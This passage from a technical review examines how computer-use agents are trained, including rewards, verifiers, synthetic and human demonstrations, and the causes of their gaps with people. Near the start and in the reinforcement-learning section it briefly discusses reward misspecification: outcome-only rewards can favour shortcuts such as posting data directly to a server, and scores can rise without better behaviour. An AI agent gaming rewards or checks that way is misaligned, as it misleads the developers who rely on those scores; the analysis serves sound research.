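Every turn in a successful attempt then gets a credit of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and every turn in a failed one gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The model becomes more likely to repeat turns with positive credit and less likely to repeat turns with negative credit. Counting turns instead of attempts keeps long failures from outweighing short successes. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, there is nothing to compare, so the group has no effect on training.

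A reward for the final state doesn't depend on how the agent did the task. A pointless click in a successful attempt gets the same 0.75 as the click that submitted the claim. An agent that fills in the form field by field earns the same reward as one that sends the data directly to the website's server. If the second method works more often, training will favour it, even though few people would do it that way.

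Tencent also tried giving more credit to the steps that mattered. An AI model identified the milestones in successful attempts and then marked which steps made progress, caused an error, recovered from an error or were unnecessary. This often cut the number of training updates by more than half but did not consistently raise the final success rate. The reward still depended only on the final state.

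Practice needs many tasks, each with a starting state and a reliable verifier. *CUA-Lite* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) brings together more than 30,000 such tasks, compared with 369 in OSWorld. Some run in lightweight copies of OSWorld's desktop, which cost much less than full virtual machines.

Verifiers are hard to write correctly. Tencent first required each one to reject the untouched starting state and accept a correct solution, but an AI audit found that about 18% of the verifiers that passed this test still didn't match their instructions. Among these, 40% were too strict about what counted as correct, which was the most common fault, and another 23% checked something meaningless.

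Tencent therefore added two more tests. The first checks that the verifier rejects a plausible but wrong result, made by slightly changing a correct one. The second checks that it accepts a legitimate solution that reaches the goal in a different way. Without the second test, training could punish an agent for using a valid method that the verifier's author hadn't thought of.

### Why short, simple tasks dominate

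Traces of computer use are harder to collect than text, which can come from any page on the internet. For each trace, developers have to recreate the starting state, carry out the actions and check the result. This is easiest for a short task in one program. *UI-Mate* explains that such tasks are therefore common in the training data, while long tasks, transfers of information between programs and recovery from mistakes are rare. Training mostly on short tasks in one program encourages narrow habits.

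Filtering adds to the imbalance. If the judge keeps only successful attempts, the data will be weighted towards tasks that agents can already do. It will also leave out the mistakes they failed to fix, which are the ones they most need examples of how to fix.

To find the gaps, Tencent sorts its tasks into a tree of programs, broad abilities and specific operations. A branch for a spreadsheet program might lead to charts and then to changing an axis label. If a branch has too few traces, the software generates more tasks for it. If a branch has plenty of tasks but agents rarely complete them, the developers check whether the tasks or their starting states are faulty. They also balance the data by length, so that the many short tasks don't hide a shortage of long ones.

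Recordings of people using computers fill some of the remaining gaps, because people can do tasks that agents can't and can work on ordinary computers.

The finished model, UI-Mate-27B, scored 77.0% on OSWorld but completed only 41.0% of 100 longer office tasks, many of which involve several programs. With partial credit, it scored 76.9% on the longer tasks. In the attempts that Tencent examined, it often left out something near the end, such as a required field or a final message.

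### Showing an agent what to do

Even a well-trained agent won't have learned a particular user's filing system or a company's usual order of work. Tencent addresses this by recording a person doing the job once. Software divides the recording into subtasks, each with a goal, a list of actions and a way to tell when it is complete. While the agent works, it receives a checklist of all the subtasks and the details of the current one.

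The agent uses the recording as a guide and can depart from it. The instructions describe each target in words, without coordinates, so the agent has to find the target on the current screen. During training, Tencent sometimes supplied demonstrations that only partly matched the screen or had nothing to do with it. It also left out small actions such as scrolling, so the model couldn't succeed by copying the instructions.

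In one test, the agent had to choose which bullet a video game character would fire. Without a demonstration, it found the right file but attached it to one copy of the character instead of the reusable template. The two operations look almost the same on screen, so the agent treated the task as finished. With a demonstration, it changed the template.

A demonstration also helped with the DS-2019 visa application from OSWorld 2.0, in a version that didn't require the agent to ask the user anything. Without the demonstration, the agent misread the documents, submitted a certificate for $12,000 when the student needed $18,000, and scored 24.5%. After being shown how to enlarge the documents and check the figures against each other, it found the right certificate and scored 99.5%.

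Demonstrations raised the share of 33 office tasks that UI-Mate-27B fully completed from 17.2% to 35.4%. These demonstrations came from a stronger agent doing the same tasks, so the result shows that the model can follow a worked solution, but not that it can learn how a person works and apply that to a related task, such as next month's expenses. To test this, Tencent has recorded people doing 45 related but different tasks, and has so far tried only ten of them in a pilot.

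## How much of the gap training data explains

UI-Mate-27B completed about twice as many office tasks when it had a worked example to consult, with no change to its training. An agent can therefore lack a skill for reasons other than a shortage of training examples, and a fair test of whether training data explains the gap has to separate those reasons from a lack of data.

### The data explanation and its rivals

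The data explanation is testable. If agents lack a behaviour because examples of it are rare in their training data, adding examples should produce it, even if the agents' tools and view of the screen stay the same. Adding the same number of unrelated examples should do much less.

Four rival explanations predict that something else would have to change.

| Explanation | What would close the gap | Example |
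| --- | --- | --- |
| The action space has no way to express the behaviour | A new action | Anthropic's click takes an end point but no path |
| The observation leaves out what the agent needs | More or better input | A fare notice disappears between two screenshots |
| The reward ignores the behaviour | A different reward | A checker passes a form whether or not the agent reviewed it |
| The agent has a cheaper route | Removing that route or making it cost more | A script replaces thirty clicks |

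Tools alone can change behaviour a great deal. When its harness took away the mouse, Claude's mix of key presses came close to a blind person's, with no retraining. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* gives a theoretical reason to expect an agent's tools and context to limit what it can do. It applies a law from the study of control systems, under which a controller needs at least as many distinct responses as there are situations that call for different ones. On this argument, a larger model can't fully make up for a missing action or for a context that leaves out something important.

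When people have taken the same test, a simple calculation shows how much of the gap a change closed:

share closed = (score after − score before) / (people's score − score before)

An agent that rises from 20% to 50% on a test where people score 80% has closed half the gap. That fraction measures how much a remedy helped, but doesn't explain why the gap existed. For instance, extra training examples might narrow a gap caused by a badly designed reward.

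### Fifty million synthetic examples

Zhang and colleagues, who built the CUActSpot test of clicking, dragging and drawing, suspected that models handle complex mouse actions badly because their training data contains few examples of them. To make more examples, they wrote software that drew documents, tables and slides and recorded the exact position of every letter, cell and shape. The software did the same for web pages and took outlined objects from a collection of photographs. OpenAI's o3 model turned most of these records into instructions with the right coordinates. For example, given an arrow and an ellipse, o3 could calculate where to drag the arrow so that its tip touched the top of the ellipse.

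The software produced about 50 million examples. Phi-Ground-Any-4B trained on roughly 19 million of them and on human recordings from *OpenCUA*. It scored 44.4% on CUActSpot, while an earlier model of the same size from the same project scored 5.0%. People could complete every item, so the new model closed about 41% of the gap between the earlier model and people.

A smaller experiment shows which examples helped. The researchers added one kind of data at a time and measured the percentage of items the model got right.

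| Training examples | Controls | Text | Tables | Canvas | Images | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 million of controls | 31.6 | 6.3 | 21.9 | 9.4 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| + 1 million of text | 34.2 | 31.3 | 28.1 | 9.4 | 4.8 | 21.5 |
| + 1 million of tables | 23.7 | 28.1 | 40.6 | 10.9 | 9.5 | 22.5 |
| + 1 million of canvas | 28.9 | 25.0 | 46.9 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 28.5 |
| + 1 million of images | 26.3 | 28.1 | 50.0 | 29.7 | 23.8 | 31.6 |
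| + 0.5 million from *OpenCUA* | 34.2 | 31.3 | 56.3 | 37.5 | 26.2 | 37.1 |

Training on text examples raised the text score by 25 points and left the canvas and image scores unchanged. Table and canvas examples also raised scores most on their own kind of target, as expected if training data explains the gap. Some skills carried over to other targets, such as when the image score rose seven points after training on canvas examples. Differences of about three points could be due to chance.

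The amount of data grew along with its variety, so the table can't separate their effects. But when the researchers trained longer on one kind of data, the gains soon stopped. They conclude that variety helped more than volume.

Adding the wrong examples can even weaken a skill. Further training on clicks in common programs raised Phi-Ground-Any-4B's score on ScreenSpot-Pro, the single-click test, from 26.3% to 41.5%. But its CUActSpot score fell from 44.4% to 36.5%, and its text score fell by almost half.

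The model solved some kinds of task that its synthetic training data didn't cover. CUActSpot has 33 detailed kinds of task, and the data covered 20 of them, but the model solved at least one item in 27. Solving one item is a low threshold, but the result suggests that a model can combine skills, such as selecting text and working inside a picture.

This is good evidence that scarce examples cause poor aim in a small model that began with no training on interfaces. It is weaker evidence about the leading models, whose developers don't publish their training data. The examples also train the model to predict every point of a drag before the drag starts, so they can't teach an agent to adjust its aim along the way.

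### Training on real shoppers

Training a model on what people chose is a better test of whether data shapes an agent's choices, as opposed to its aim. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 31,865 Amazon sessions from 3,526 shoppers who had consented to data collection. The model had to predict each shopper's next action from the text of each page and everything the shopper had done so far. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the shopper's action exactly, including the product clicked or the words typed.

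The researchers then fine-tuned several small models (trained them further) on examples of this task, which paired shoppers' actions with reasons written by Claude. The table gives the percentage of actions predicted correctly.

| Model | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.25 | 17.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.25 | 15.84 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.93 | 15.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model | 11.86 | Not fine-tuned |

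Fine-tuning also changed how the models behaved. Shoppers searched 2.82 times per session on average, more than seven times as often as they used filters. Without fine-tuning, Claude and DeepSeek-R1 tended to keep their first search term, use too many filters and buy too often. The fine-tuned models searched repeatedly and more often left without buying, as people do. After one shopper searched for "tee conector", the fine-tuned Qwen model predicted the corrected spelling, while Claude clicked on a product.

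The model, page text and available actions stayed the same, so the new examples must have caused the change. That doesn't explain why the original models bought so much. Lu and colleagues suspect that developers had trained those models to complete tasks. If so, the reward for completing tasks caused the problem, and training on human data helped correct it.

We also can't say how much of the gap the fine-tuning closed, because nobody measured how well one shopper could predict another's next click. That score would be far below 100%, since even the same person might not repeat a typing mistake. On a second set of shopping sessions, the same Qwen model's score rose from 4.10% to 35.14%, so the figure depends heavily on the sessions.

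Tang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior*, tested one of the rival explanations by giving some versions of their agent page text and others screenshots. Each version first learned to imitate real shoppers' actions, and some were then rewarded for making the whole session resemble a real one. "Category overlap" measures, from 0 to 100, how closely the agent's products matched the kinds of product the real shopper chose.

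| Input and training | Category overlap | Rate of opening product pages | Steps per session |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real shoppers | Not applicable | 29.6% | 13.5 |
| Text, imitation | 19.0 | 6.3% | 13.8 |
| Text, imitation and reward | 24.4 | 7.6% | 15.6 |
| Screenshots, imitation | 30.0 | 24.6% | 15.3 |
| Screenshots, imitation and reward | 32.6 | 32.9% | 16.3 |

Switching from text to screenshots raised the overlap by 8 to 11 points, while adding the reward raised it by 3 to 5. The agents that read text seldom opened product pages, even after training on thousands of real sessions. They never received the product photographs, so the human examples couldn't teach them to react to those.

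Training a model to imitate one step at a time can also make the whole session strange. *Shop-R1* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rewarded a model for matching the type and details of each action. When Tang and colleagues retested that method, its sessions averaged almost 20 steps, compared with 13.5 for people. Their own best agent was more convincing, but judges still preferred the real shopper's session in 74% of comparisons.

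The same examples may also affect two models differently. In *Architecture-Sensitive Supervised Fine-Tuning for Screen-Conditioned Action Prediction*, Bissa, Vyas and Jain (2026) trained two models to write a user's reasons for an action. One model's reasons were much closer to people's own words than those of leading models without this training, while the other's were no closer. The study measured stated reasons rather than actions, so its results are only a reason for caution about generalising from one model.

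### When human recordings made an agent worse

In *ProCUA-SFT Technical Report*, Jung, Lu and colleagues (2026) started with UI-TARS, a small open model that completed 26.3% of OSWorld tasks. After further training on AgentNet, the human recordings from *OpenCUA*, it completed 8% to 10%. The same model reached 45.0% after training on ProCUA, the researchers' own collection of 93,000 attempts by the AI model Kimi-K2.5.

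The researchers attribute AgentNet's poor result to short tasks, too few workflows that use several programs, and errors in the recordings. ProCUA's attempts averaged about 30 steps, compared with 19 in AgentNet.

Two other differences favoured ProCUA. Its tasks resembled the test, since nearly half of the labelled attempts used LibreOffice and some of the starting desktops came from OSWorld's own setup files. Training on ProCUA also ran for about 4,800 updates, compared with 750 for AgentNet. Early in the ProCUA run the model scored 11.7%, so switching to a new dataset seems to have been disruptive in itself. Longer training can't be the whole explanation, because the model was back to its original score after about 700 updates on ProCUA. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the same human recordings also improved the model's aim.

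Jung and colleagues also tested which kind of variety mattered, using the same amount of training each time. Choosing examples evenly across combinations of programs gave 30.9% on OSWorld, choosing without regard to variety gave 27.3%, and choosing evenly across sets of actions gave 24.9%. This is consistent with the CUActSpot result, because most OSWorld tasks need no dragging. More examples of a rare action help on a test that requires it, but they can displace examples that would help more on another test.

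The dataset that improved the results probably also made the model work less like a person. Clicks made up 63% of the actions in the human recordings but 41% in Kimi's attempts, which used the keyboard more. In a sample of Kimi's attempts, about 36% never returned to an earlier screen, so they contained no examples of going back after a mistake.

### Learning specialised software with and without retraining

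Recordings of people using professional software are particularly scarce. *CUA-Suite* (2026) tries to address this shortage with continuous video of experts at work. *OS-Wizard* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) instead had AI models read tutorials and explore the software, either by clicking or by sending commands in the program's own language. The researchers kept 10,919 attempts that passed automatic checks.

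Training Qwen3.5-27B on these attempts raised its score on ScienceBoard, a set of tasks in scientific programs such as the molecule viewer ChimeraX, from 5.9% to 64.1%. People scored 59.8%. Training on human-collected data raised the model's score to only 9.5%.

More training examples kept helping, but by less each time. The model scored 36.5% with 10,000 examples, each a single step of an attempt, 55.0% with 20,000 and 64.1% with all 54,938. The kind of example mattered too. With 20,000 examples from attempts that used no code, the model scored 26.6%, though part of that difference may be because those attempts covered different tasks.

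The gain was much smaller elsewhere. On OSWorld, where the model could use only the mouse and keyboard, its score rose from 39.1% to 42.9%. Evidently, it had mostly learned how to use particular programs.

An agent can also get such knowledge without retraining. *TutorialGUI* (Fu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) turned official tutorials into short procedures, each with a goal, starting conditions, steps and an expected result. An agent tried the procedures in the real program, filled in missing steps, and then looked for related operations that the tutorials didn't cover. During a test, the model received at most two procedures and one card of background facts.

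The table gives ScienceBoard scores averaged across six programs. By the same average, people score about 60%.

| Model | Without help | With procedures | Share of the gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.9% | 48.2% | 70% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 30.4% | 45.3% | 50% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 9.2% | 24.3% | 30% |

Giving GPT-5.5 passages from the original tutorials raised its score by less than five points, so testing and completing the procedures mattered. But in the mapping program GRASS GIS, Qwen3.8-Max did slightly worse with the procedures than without them.

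These results make it hard to assign the gap to a single cause. Training examples closed all of it for one model, and better instructions closed up to 70% of it for others. The two shares can't be added, because examples and instructions supply much of the same knowledge. A person new to ChimeraX would have the same problem and could also solve it by practising or reading the manual.

### Reinforcement learning without demonstrations

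One objection to the data explanation is that reinforcement learning has raised scores sharply without more recordings of people. *SCALECUA* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on synthetic tasks with automatic checks, and the model then scored 54.0% on ScienceBoard. The larger Qwen3.5-27B scored 5.9% on the same benchmark before Liu and colleagues trained it.

This is strong evidence against the claim that agents need human demonstrations to get good results. The broader data explanation survives, because in reinforcement learning the agent's own attempts serve as the examples. But the agent has to succeed occasionally before it can learn from success. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

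P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An agent with a 10% chance of completing a task on each attempt has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in eight independent attempts. If its chance per attempt is 0.1%, that figure drops to 0.8%. Demonstrations can help by making the first successes more likely.

*Customer-R1* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on shopping sessions. The reward depended on matching the real shopper's next action, so even the version without imitation used human data.

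| Training | Next actions predicted correctly |
| --- | --- |
| None | 7.32% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 24.72% |
| Imitation only | 35.14% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 39.58% |

The model trained only by reinforcement learning almost always predicted a click. Shoppers typed 76 times in the test, but the model predicted typing four times and was right once. It never predicted that a shopper would leave, though shoppers left 40 times.

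The size of the reward explains only one of these failures well. Correctly predicting that the shopper would leave earned 1 point, compared with 1,000 for most kinds of click, so training did little to reinforce it. Correct typing earned 2,000, the highest reward, but training probably did little to reinforce it either, because the model could rarely predict the exact words and so seldom received the reward. Training the model by imitation first gave it a more balanced mix of actions.

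Reinforcement learning also needs a way to measure success. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) points out that many real tasks have no machine-readable success criteria. A program can check whether a hotel costs less than €100, but not easily whether the agent compared enough hotels. Training can therefore raise the agent's score without changing how it researches hotels.

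Developers often combine the two methods, which makes their effects hard to separate. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) looked for weak areas after each training run, then updated both the recorded examples and the practice tasks. Performance rose as the model, the tasks and the computing infrastructure grew, so the rise doesn't show how much the data contributed.

### Likely causes of seven differences

In the table, "high" confidence means an experiment or the software itself shows the cause directly. "Moderate" means the evidence comes from small models or indirect comparisons, and "low" means nobody has isolated the cause.

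| Difference from people | Best-supported cause | Main evidence | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pointers jump instead of following a path | Action space | The usual click action has no field for a path | High |
| Poor dragging | Scarce examples | Varied examples improved aim in Zhang and colleagues' small model | Moderate |
| Search-centred navigation | Unclear; the prompt and goal may matter most | Agents searched more than people in Spotify but less on Amazon | Low |
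| Shallow research | Stopping too early, possibly because rewards ignore thoroughness | Slower versions of the same research products scored higher | Low |
| Missing context | Observation | Procedures from Fu and colleagues helped without retraining | High |
| Weak recovery from mistakes | Scarce examples of agents' own mistakes | Bu and colleagues' model noticed more mistakes after training on such examples | Moderate |
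| Preference for code | A cheaper route, strengthened by training | Code halved the number of model calls on OSWorld, and OpenAI trains models to use it | Moderate |

A new action may still need training before an agent uses it well. *Tuning Qwen2.5-VL to Improve Its Web Interaction Skills* (2026) gave a model separate actions for moving the pointer and clicking. Fine-tuning taught it to move the pointer, compare its position with the target and only then click. The pointer could still jump to each new position, but the model could now correct its aim before clicking, as a person does.

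A shortage of training examples can't be the only reason the leading models drag poorly. GPT-6 Astra could drag accurately in simple scenes, but it used feedback badly when the mouse responded in an unfamiliar way. Training on more single-step drags would probably not fix this.

Missing context includes facts about the user as well as the software. Wang and colleagues' best shopping model was 39.58% accurate with the user's own profile, 37.80% with no profile, and 28.94% with another person's profile.

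Cost is unlikely to be the only reason models prefer code, since models with the same tools and advice still chose different routes.

No experiment has yet settled how much training data explains the gap in navigation and research. Researchers could train two groups of copies of one model on the same web tasks, using examples of careful human research for one group and quick searches for the other. They could then give both groups the same tools and time, and reward half of each group for finding more relevant sources. If the examples made the difference, the copies trained on careful research would search more thoroughly even without the reward.
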